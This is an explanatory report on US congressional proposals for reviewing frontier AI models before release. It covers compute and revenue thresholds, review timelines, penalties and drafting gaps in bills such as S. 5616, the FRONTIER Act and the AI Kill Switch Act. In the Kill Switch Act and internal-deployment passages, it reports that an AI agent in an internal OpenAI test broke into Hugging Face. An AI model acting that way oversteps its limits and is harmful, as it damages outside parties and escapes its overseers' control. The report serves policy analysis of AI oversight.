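# Federal safety review offices and security duties for frontier AI developers in US legislation

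## How Congress came to propose federal review of frontier AI

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have proposed several federal bodies that would examine the most capable AI models for severe dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon. The proposals would also set rules for how developers test those models and protect them from theft. The clearest design is S. 5616, a Senate bill of December 2024 that would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. Congress never voted on it. About a dozen related proposals came before or after, most in the second half of 2026, and none has become law. Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 survey from the law firm Baker McKenzie, still listed the federal plans as proposals only. On 4 December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final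 bill, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Government experts already test some frontier AI models with the companies' permission. Congress has been debating whether to require this testing by law and what should happen when a model does badly.

### Models, weights and red-teaming

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. "Most capable" is hard to enforce in a statute, so most bills instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, uses that figure, and so does the FRONTIER Act of 2026, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). S. 5616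 would also have required data centers to report themselves to the government if they could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a data center would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs take longer because they fall well short of theoretical speed.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *Toward a Federal Framework* that weights scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons, and so determine how an input becomes an output. Weights can be stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model without paying for the training. Much of what the bills call security therefore means guarding the file.

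Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Developers can't recall those copies if a danger turns up later. S. 5616 would have counted both selling access and releasing weights as deployment.

In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries, trying to make the model produce harmful output or behave badly and recording what worked. S. 5616 defines it as "structured adversarial testing" and limits it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and cyber risks.

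### Bills, statutes, orders and promises

News coverage tends not to distinguish between the kinds of document involved here. A bill is a proposal that a member of Congress has introduced. It goes to a committee, where most bills stay. To become a statute, it must pass the House and the Senate in identical form and then be signed by the President, or Congress must override his veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Each Congress lasts two years, and unfinished bills expire when it ends. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any pending bills that have not become law by then.

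Members of Congress also publish proposals that are not bills. A framework or outline lists aims. A discussion draft has full legal text, but its sponsors have released it for comment without introducing it. Several of the best-known proposals were never introduced as bills.

An executive order is the President's instruction to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the President that power, and the next president can cancel it on taking office. A voluntary agreement is even weaker, because a company can withdraw without breaking any law.

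### From licensing to a review office, 2023 to 2025

Licensing was a respectable idea in 2023, when OpenAI itself advocated licenses for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license the developers of the most advanced models. The framework was a short list of principles, and the senators never turned the licensing plan into a statute.

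That same month, a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, chaired by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire with Mitt Romney of Utah as its senior Republican, held a hearing on AI and national security. The findings that open S. 5616 cite testimony from the hearing that advanced models could help bring about extreme national security risks and that the government "may lack authorities" to respond. The bills that followed mostly try to give the government that authority.

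President Joe Biden based Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, on his existing authority under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President demand information from industry for the national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights, and their red-teaming results. The order required these reports but gave nobody the power to hold a model back. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, but CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills to the order.

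In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would house a new AI Safety Institute. The institute would do much of the government's testing, but no statute had created it. In April 2024 a group of senators including Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act to establish it in law. According to the sponsors' summary, reprinted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), the institute would write voluntary guidelines with industry, so the bill would have put no duty on developers. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued the testing. CSIS sees the new name as part of a wider retreat from the word "safety", as Britain's institute had already become the AI Security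 Institute.

Also in April 2024, Romney and fellow Republican Jerry Moran published a framework with Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent. They proposed federal oversight of frontier models for a narrow set of extreme risks and left open which agency should do it. Hassan then joined the four, and they chose the Department of Commerce. They introduced the resulting bill, S. 5616, on 19 December 2024, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Congress and Romney's time in the Senate both ended fifteen days later, which was too soon for the bill to pass, as its sponsors surely knew. Romney told the trade outlet MeriTalk and others that he hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration. The bill is best read as a worked-out design that somebody else might adopt.

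Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Blumenthal said a federal entity would check models for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, according to Biometric Update. This was a much wider remit than Romney's group had wanted. That November, Young and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a narrower bill under which the National Security Agency would write a security framework for sensitive AI systems (PYMNTS, 2025). Neither bill has become law.

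The politics were against all of them. Trump opened his AI Action Plan of July 2025 by attacking "red tape and onerous regulation," and in December 2025 he ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California still enacted a frontier transparency law in September 2025, and New York followed in December, according to CSIS. The state laws gave deregulators a reason to want a federal statute of their own, since Congress can displace state law (known as preemption) and an executive order by itself generally can't.

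### Mythos and the summer of 2026

Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, changed the mood in Washington. Anthropic restricted the release of the model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explored government review of models before deployment, for the first time under this administration. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe."

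The actual order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, was milder. It set up a voluntary framework in which participating companies give the government access to models before deployment, and it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). CAISI meanwhile added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Then on 12 June the government issued an export control directive that cut off non-U.S. citizens from the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. The directive fits awkwardly with the order, because the administration used an older power to restrict two models just ten days after ruling out mandatory licensing.

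In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 269-page draft would have written CAISI into statute, among many other provisions. Obernolte and Trahan split it up because a single bill might have gone to eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, and that none had reached the floor by 17 September.

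The part about frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm dates the bill to June, apparently confusing it with the draft.

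Two other House members, California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Rep. Whitesides's office announced a more modest measure, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems are doing the research used to develop their successors. The measure responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help pace automated AI development.

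### The autumn and the election

Proposals came in quick succession from September. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Mills reports that the American AI Security Act, which would impose mandatory requirements, was introduced on 18 September, but this date is provisional because it comes from one small news site.

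Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House a day later. It would pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running. Both versions are in committee, according to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. On 1 October, Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposed bank-style federal charters, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes as a framework, not an introduced bill. The White House stayed with voluntary commitments. In September, the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors.

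The Democrats then won the midterm elections of 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is hard to say how far this was a vote about frontier models. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but the question did not separate the two, so the figure could include people concerned only about their electricity bills. The same voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. A more relevant September poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

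On 19 November, a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus launched in the House with 26 members, seven of them Republicans, led by George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). A caucus is a group of members that cannot advance a bill by itself, but this one plans to help write legislation. The same day, Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, a name Senator Mark Warner had used in July for a different plan. Trahan also published a summary that day of a reworked FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not signed on to.

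By 4 December the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Romney's group had picked the same department two years earlier, but he never had as much backing.

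A law is still not very close. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so even a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Trump has objected to anything that might slow the industry. If everyone voted, overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so supporters would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare, the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the others have none.

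In the table, "binding" means that the proposal would put legal duties on developers if Congress enacted it.

| Proposal | Date | Main sponsors | Body | Binding or voluntary | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Independent licensing body | Binding | Framework only |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | April 2024 | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | AI Safety Institute, by statute | Voluntary | Lapsed January 2025 |
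| Romney group's framework | April 2024 | Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I) | Oversight body, agency left open | Binding | Became S. 5616 |
| S. 5616 | 19 December 2024 | The same four and Hassan (D) | AI Safety Review Office, Commerce | Binding | Lapsed January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Testing program, Energy | Binding | Introduced; not law |
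| Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | CAISI, by statute | Binding | Draft, since split; no floor vote by 17 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Commerce; new regulator in revised version | Binding | In committee; Trahan's revision under discussion, 4 December 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | 23 July 2026 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | None; powers for Homeland Security | Binding | In committee, 26 November 2026 |
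| American AI Security Act | 18 September 2026, per Mills | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Binding | Introduced, per the same account |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | 23–24 September 2026 | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Binding | In committee |
| National AI Charter Act | 1 October 2026 | Jayapal (D) | National AI Charter Authority | Binding | Framework only, 28 November 2026 |
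| SAFE AI Act | 19 November 2026 | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | New regulator, Commerce | Binding | Discussion draft, 4 December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | 3 December 2026 | Schiff (D) | New regulator, Commerce | Binding | Introduced, 3 December 2026 |

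## Which developers and models the bills cover

Drafters have tried three kinds of test to separate frontier developers from others: how much compute went into a model, how much money its developer earns or spends, and how the model performs in evaluations of dangerous abilities. Each test would miss some dangerous models. Most of the bills start from compute, the House bills of 2026 add a financial test, and only the executive order of June 2026 relies on measured ability.

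### Counting operations

S. 5616 covered a model only if it met three conditions: its training used more than 10^26 operations; it was either general-purpose or designed for outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities; and users in the United States could access it. A specialised biology model trained with 10^25 operations therefore fell outside the bill, however good it was at designing pathogens. The access condition fit poorly with the sponsors' aim of having the office examine models before release, when no outside user can access them yet. A court would probably have read the condition to cover a model that was about to be released, but is unlikely to have extended it to one that its developer kept for internal use.

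A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, using a common approximation:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are roughly the model's weights. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token, about two to produce the model's prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

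For a model with 500 billion parameters (5×10^11) and 30 trillion tokens of training text (3×10^13), the formula gives 6 × 5×10^11 × 3×10^13 = 9×10^25 operations. That is 10% below the threshold of 10^26, so the bills that use this threshold would not cover the model. They would cover it if it were trained on 40 trillion tokens, which would take 1.2×10^26 operations. The cutoff for a model of this size is about 33 trillion tokens. A model is unlikely to become dangerous at exactly that point, but any numerical threshold has this problem. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction should go into the formula.

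After the first training run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add all of this computation to the total. Suppose the model with 9×10^25 operations generates five trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on all of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes another six, which adds 8 × 5×10^11 × 5×10^12, or 2×10^25, operations. The total is now 1.1×10^26, so the developer has a frontier model even though it collected no more text.

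(The bill as filed appears to print "10 × 26" where it needs an exponent, which would literally cover anything above 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended figure.)

S. 5616 referred only to the "total quantity" of compute. That probably includes later training, but the bill had no counting rule to confirm this.

### Revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers above the compute threshold into three tiers, and developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the tier below. A frontier developer is any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its finances. A large frontier developer also has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending.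 The top tier would probably include about five companies today, and only they would have to retain a government-licensed private assessor.

The amounts are totals over the preceding 36 months, so $50 million in revenue averages less than $17 million a year. Few companies that have spent a billion dollars on AI will earn less than that, so the spending threshold mostly determines which developers are in the large tier. Revenue from any source counts, including advertising. Spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, regardless of how the company accounts for it. A developer's tier could change on the first day of any month.

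Both totals also include the developer's affiliates, but the FRONTIER Act defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a parent company that owns the laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting slip, and the sponsors should fix it, because the affiliate rule needs to cover a parent's money.

The bill's predecessor, a draft released in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, sorted developers above the compute threshold by revenue alone. A frontier developer needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and a large one needed more than $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the California and New York laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. The federal draft would therefore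 have exempted some companies that state law covers.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets its compute threshold by dollar value rather than amount. It covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product incorporating one, if it offers the technology to third parties through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must together also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

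Whether $100 million buys 10^26 operations, the usual threshold, depends on the price of computing. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7×10^25 operations, which is a bit below the threshold. At $1 an hour, it buys 1.4×10^26. A fixed dollar threshold therefore allows more computation as chips get cheaper, and a model that the bill covers one year could fall outside it the next.

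The $500 million condition could delay coverage of new models, which earn nothing in the year before their release. Unless the Department of Homeland Security treats successive models as one "technology", the bill would not cover a new model until the January after its release, by which time the developer may well have replaced it.

| Proposal and tier | Compute | Revenue | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
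| S. 5616 | Above 10^26 operations | No test | No test |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Above 10^26 operations | No test | No test |
| Great American AI Act draft: frontier | Above 10^26 operations | Above $50 million, previous year | No test |
| Great American AI Act draft: large | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million, previous year | No test |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier | Above 10^26 operations | No test | No test |
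| FRONTIER Act: large | Above 10^26 operations | Above $50 million over 36 months | At least $1 billion over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | Above 10^26 operations | Above $5 billion over 36 months | At least $10 billion over 36 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Worth more than $100 million | At least $500 million from the technology, previous year | No test |
| Executive Order 14409 | No test; classified cyber benchmark | No test | No test |

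The main argument for money tests is that small companies are less able to do the work the bills require. California legislators added a $100 million revenue threshold to one of their frontier bills "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. That is a sensible reason to give small companies lighter duties but a weaker reason to exempt them altogether, because a model's ability to help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

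### Measuring what a model can do

Executive Order 14409 uses a model's cyber capabilities, rather than a threshold in operations or dollars, to determine whether the model is a "covered frontier model" for the voluntary early-access scheme. It gave the National Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for this purpose. The government cares about compute only as a rough guide to what a model can do, and a benchmark measures that more directly. A small model that was very good at breaking into computers would qualify as readily as a huge one.

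The law firm Linklaters (2026) warns that developers may not know the precise thresholds until the government has decided whether a model meets them. This does little harm in a voluntary scheme, where a developer would at worst receive an unexpected invitation. It would be hard to defend in a statute with penalties, because a company could break the law with no way of knowing that it applied. Congress could publish the threshold and keep only the test questions secret. The order's benchmark is also narrow, since it would exclude a model with alarming knowledge of biology but mediocre hacking skills.

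The bigger difficulty with capability tests is timing. Nobody can test a model until the developer has trained at least an early version, and by then a thief may already have copied the weights. Developers know in advance how much compute they will use, so a compute threshold can impose security duties before there is anything to steal. The result of a capability test also depends on how hard the testers try, whereas two people who count compute honestly should get about the same number.

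### Start-ups, small models and secretive laboratories

S. 5616 defined a developer as anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model, and it set no minimum size. A start-up with ten employees that fine-tuned a covered model on legal documents would have had the same duties as the company that built the original. On a plain reading, so would a customer who used the original developer's own fine-tuning service. This fits badly with the bill's opening declaration that new requirements should not bar new entrants. Fine-tuning is a reasonable concern because it can remove a model's safeguards at very little cost. But the bill could have limited the definition to fine-tuning that changes a model's dangerous abilities or its safeguards, which would have excluded the start-up.

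The FRONTIER Act is harder to interpret. Its count includes later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and it doesn't require the earlier model to be the developer's own. The start-up's total could therefore include the 1.2×10^26 operations that somebody else used to train the earlier model. However, a frontier developer must itself have trained a frontier model, and a few hours of fine-tuning arguably doesn't count as training one. The Great American AI Act draft was clearer, because it counted only later training by the developer of the same model. If the FRONTIER Act did cover the start-up, the company would be in the lowest tier, where the duties are mainly publishing and reporting.

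Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, creates a more serious gap because the small model gains much of the large one's skill. For example, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6×10^24 operations, less than 4% of the threshold. If a 500-billion-parameter model generated one trillion of those tokens, that would add about 10^24 operations, and the total would still be under 5%. The small model would reach the threshold only if a bill also counted the large model's original training, which neither S. 5616 nor the FRONTIER Act does.

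The Kill Switch Act is slightly broader because it refers to the computing power used in developing a system, which could include experiments and the generation of training data. Even with those included, the computing power for the small model would probably cost far less than $100 million. None of the compute thresholds in these bills count the operations a model performs after release either, although a model can often solve harder problems when it runs for longer.

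The Great American AI Act draft would not have covered a rich laboratory with no revenue, whatever it trained. The FRONTIER Act closes most of this gap because its lowest tier has no financial test and applies as soon as a developer starts to train a frontier model. The laboratory would still not reach the large tier, even if it spent $20 billion, because that tier requires both revenue and spending. Requiring either one would fix this, but it would also add established companies with modest AI budgets that trained one big model. Requiring only the spending would cover the laboratory without adding those companies.

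S. 5616 had no financial threshold, but its access condition would have exempted a laboratory that never released anything. The Kill Switch Act would also exempt such a laboratory. The Act might not even cover the incident its sponsors had in mind, in which an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast, the agent was running in an internal test on a model that OpenAI had not released. The Act covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and it excludes incidents within "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors could argue that an agent that attacks an outside company is no longer part of the test, but amending the definition would be better.

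### Foreign models

If a Chinese company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and posts the weights online, and an American company downloads and runs it, both S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act cover the Chinese company on paper. S. 5616 applied to any "person" of any nationality and counted an open-source release as deployment. The FRONTIER Act covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". Enforcement would be difficult because American officials can't easily inspect training records in China, so they may have to guess whether the model exceeded the threshold.

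The American company has not trained a model, so neither bill would treat it as a developer. If it fine-tuned the model, it would become a developer under S. 5616, and it would then be the only party a US court could easily reach. The Kill Switch Act would instead cover an American cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting the model. It would not cover a Chinese developer that only gives its weights away, because that developer runs no hosted service and earns nothing from the model.

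S. 5616 would have partly addressed the problem of foreign training by requiring sellers of advanced chips and providers of cloud computing to collect the names and locations of foreign customers and report transactions that could threaten national security. This would have given the government some information about foreign training on American hardware, but none about training on Chinese chips. Legislators disagree about how far to extend duties beyond model developers. CSIS contrasts the California and New York laws, which bind only model developers, with California's defunct S.B. 1047, which also put obligations on compute providers and auditors.

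### Moving the line

There is no official count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish their training compute, and no general federal rule now requires them to report it. Outsiders estimate it from chips, training time and budgets, with wide margins of error. The number of models above the threshold will almost certainly grow as compute gets cheaper, and the threshold, which Biometric Update says drafters set deliberately high, will start to cover ordinary commercial models.

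That is an argument for raising the threshold over time. Better training methods are an argument for lowering it, because they let a developer reach the same dangerous ability with fewer operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. The bill directs the official to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", even though algorithmic advances mostly favor lowering the thresholds, which the official could not do.

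The sponsors presumably want to assure small companies that a regulator can't expand its own authority. Other bills set similar limits. Under S. 5616, the Commerce Secretary would have recommended changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. An early California bill with a $100 million training-cost threshold also left any change to the legislature, and a California Assembly committee analysis presented this as reassurance. But Congress is slow, and it is unlikely to vote quickly when a dangerous model appears at 5×10^25 operations.

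The Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to rewrite the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department would consider a system's capabilities, how the developer makes the weights available and the burden on small businesses. This would keep the definitions current, but it would also let the department decide almost entirely for itself whom it regulates.

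A better approach would keep a compute threshold as the first filter but let the regulator add individual models below it if tests show CBRN or cyber abilities above a published level. Companies could still predict in nearly every case whether the law applied to them, and the law could reach distilled models trained with little compute. Neither S. 5616 nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the regulator this power. There may be a chance to add it, since Trahan's revision still had no bill text on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

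## How a government review before release would work

A bill can create four kinds of process before a covered model's release, which differ in what the developer must do and whether officials can block the release. With notification, the developer tells the government that it plans to release a model, usually attaching test results. With access, officials can use the model or receive its weights so that they can test it themselves. In a review, officials reach a judgment about the model, which may or may not bind the developer. Under licensing, the developer can't release the model until officials give permission.

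A review that lets officials refuse a release is close to licensing. The difference matters most when officials do nothing, because a developer has to keep waiting for a license but can usually go ahead once the time for a review runs out. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 proposed licensing. S. 5616 proposed notification, followed by a review that officials could choose to open, and several later bills start with access.

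### From notice to decision in S. 5616

Under S. 5616, the government would have designed the evaluation and developers would have run it. The Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of the review office would have had a year from enactment to design the evaluation and issue regulations. Reviews could hardly have started before the evaluation was ready.

The evaluation would have had to measure whether a model could produce outputs that raise CBRN or cyber risks above the baseline of what a person could do without a frontier model. The Under Secretary could not have required developers to use it for any other risk, such as a model's ability to write propaganda. This limit was deliberate. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Hassan's office described the bill as dealing "exclusively" with extreme threats to national security. The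 Under Secretary would also have written standard scoring guides for judging whether a model's safeguards were sufficient.

Before deploying a model, the developer would run the evaluation and send the Under Secretary a written notice with the results. The Under Secretary then "may initiate a review" but doesn't have to. In a review, officials would apply the rubrics to the results, decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, and check that it was complying with the rest of the Act. They could demand any further materials they considered necessary, which could presumably include the weights. But the bill doesn't require officials to test anything themselves, and an ordinary review might consist only of reading the developer's own results, which depend on how hard the developer looked for problems.

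Officials would have 90 days to finish the review from the day the Under Secretary accepted the notice. The bill doesn't define acceptance or set a deadline for it, so an office with a backlog could delay the start of the 90 days by returning notices as incomplete. After the review, the Under Secretary would have five days to tell the developer the result.

The Under Secretary could prohibit deployment if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security. The review is broader and also covers compliance with the Act's other requirements. The office could therefore fine a developer that failed to protect its weights, but could not prohibit deployment for that reason alone. The bill also has no express middle option, such as approval for vetted customers only. Officials who wanted that outcome would have had to negotiate it informally, using the threat of refusal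 as leverage.

A developer that was refused would receive an explanation and any technical feedback the Under Secretary thought appropriate. It could then request a new review, which the bill calls a rereview. The Under Secretary would have to open this one, give it priority and finish within 90 days of receiving the request. A rereview would be useful to a developer that has improved its safeguards. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. This option suits a developer that thinks the refusal was wrong, but it is a fairly weak protection because the Secretary is the Under Secretary's superior in the same department and may well have already approved the refusal informally.

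### A refusal and a second attempt

Suppose an invented developer, Alder Labs, sends its notice on 1 March. The Under Secretary takes a week to accept it, and officials then use all the time the bill allows. They reject the model, Alder spends a month improving its safeguards, and the model passes its rereview.

| Date | Event | Days since notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Alder sends its notice and test results | 0 |
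| 8 March | The Under Secretary accepts the notice | 7 |
| 5 June | Last day to finish the review | 96 |
| 10 June | Last day to tell Alder; the Under Secretary prohibits deployment | 101 |
| 10 July | Alder requests a rereview | 131 |
| 7 October | Last day to finish the rereview | 220 |
| 12 October | Last day to tell Alder; Alder can deploy | 225 |

The process takes about seven and a half months (225 days), long enough for a competitor to release a newer model. Officials take 195 of those days, including the week before acceptance.

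If Alder instead appealed on 10 June and won, it could deploy by 8 September. If it lost the appeal and only then asked for a rereview, it might have to wait until 11 December. A sensible developer would pursue the appeal and the rereview at the same time, which nothing in the bill prevents.

Officials could work faster than this, and they might not open a review at all, but the bill doesn't require them to tell the developer if they decide against one. A cautious company would therefore wait until 10 June even if nobody in the office ever looked at its file. A short deadline for opening a review, say 15 days, would have spared most developers this wait with almost no loss of safety.

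### Fines and prison

S. 5616 would make it illegal to deploy a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited. Anyone who did so knowingly could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Under Secretary would also have to fine anyone who broke any provision of the Act. The fine could be up to $1 million a day, and the bill sets no minimum. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the Act, for example by ordering a company to switch off a model.

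A maximum fine of $1 million a day might not deter the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue over 36 months, or about $4.6 million a day. For a company of that size, the fine would be a little over a fifth of revenue, and a larger company might treat it as a routine expense. A court order or the risk of prison would probably worry executives more.

But the prison sentence applies only after a prohibition, which requires a review, which in turn requires a notice from the developer. A company that released a model without notifying anyone would face fines and a possible court order, but its executives would not risk prison under the Act. A developer that expects a refusal therefore has a reason not to send the notice. Congress could fix this by making it a crime to knowingly deploy a model without notice.

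### Gaps in the text of S. 5616

In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy praised S. 5616 as the first federal bill to provide for "robust oversight" of frontier AI. The group was campaigning for such legislation, and the bill's text is weaker than the group's praise suggests.

The biggest gap is that the bill has no express standstill, a requirement that developers wait for the result of a review before release. A developer could run the evaluation, send its notice and release the model the same day. The Under Secretary could still prohibit the model later, and a company that sells access would probably then have to stop, but a prohibition would come too late to contain the model if the company had already published the weights.

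The sponsors can't have wanted this, since they called the procedure a "pre-deployment review". The Secretary of Commerce could probably have closed the gap, because the bill let the Secretary set timelines for the notice by regulation. A rule requiring notice at least 95 days before release would have had much the same effect as a standstill. Putting the standstill in the statute would still have been better, because a later Secretary could not have removed it.

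S. 5616 gives the Under Secretary no clear power to withdraw a model already on the market, even if researchers discover three months after it was cleared that it can help an amateur make a nerve agent. The power to prohibit depends on a review, and the review depends on a notice from someone "seeking to deploy" the model. Later bills address this problem with emergency orders. S. 5616 also doesn't specify whether a developer must send a new notice when it substantially updates a model.

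S. 5616 counts only access "outside the custody of the developer" as deployment, so Alder could keep using its prohibited model internally, for instance to write code for the model's successor. An internal model can still do harm outside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face showed in July 2026. The definition also covers even small releases. Giving ten trusted customers a preview would count as deployment, and so might hiring an outside firm to red-team the model, which would have created a legal problem for a developer that wanted independent testing before it filed its notice.

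The bill also lets the Attorney General take developers to court, but it doesn't set out how developers could sue to challenge a prohibition. General federal administrative law would probably allow such a lawsuit anyway. A judge would ask whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, and would probably defer heavily to officials on national security. The case could easily last longer than the model's commercial life. Congress could have named a court to hear these challenges and given it a deadline.

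### Access without a power to refuse

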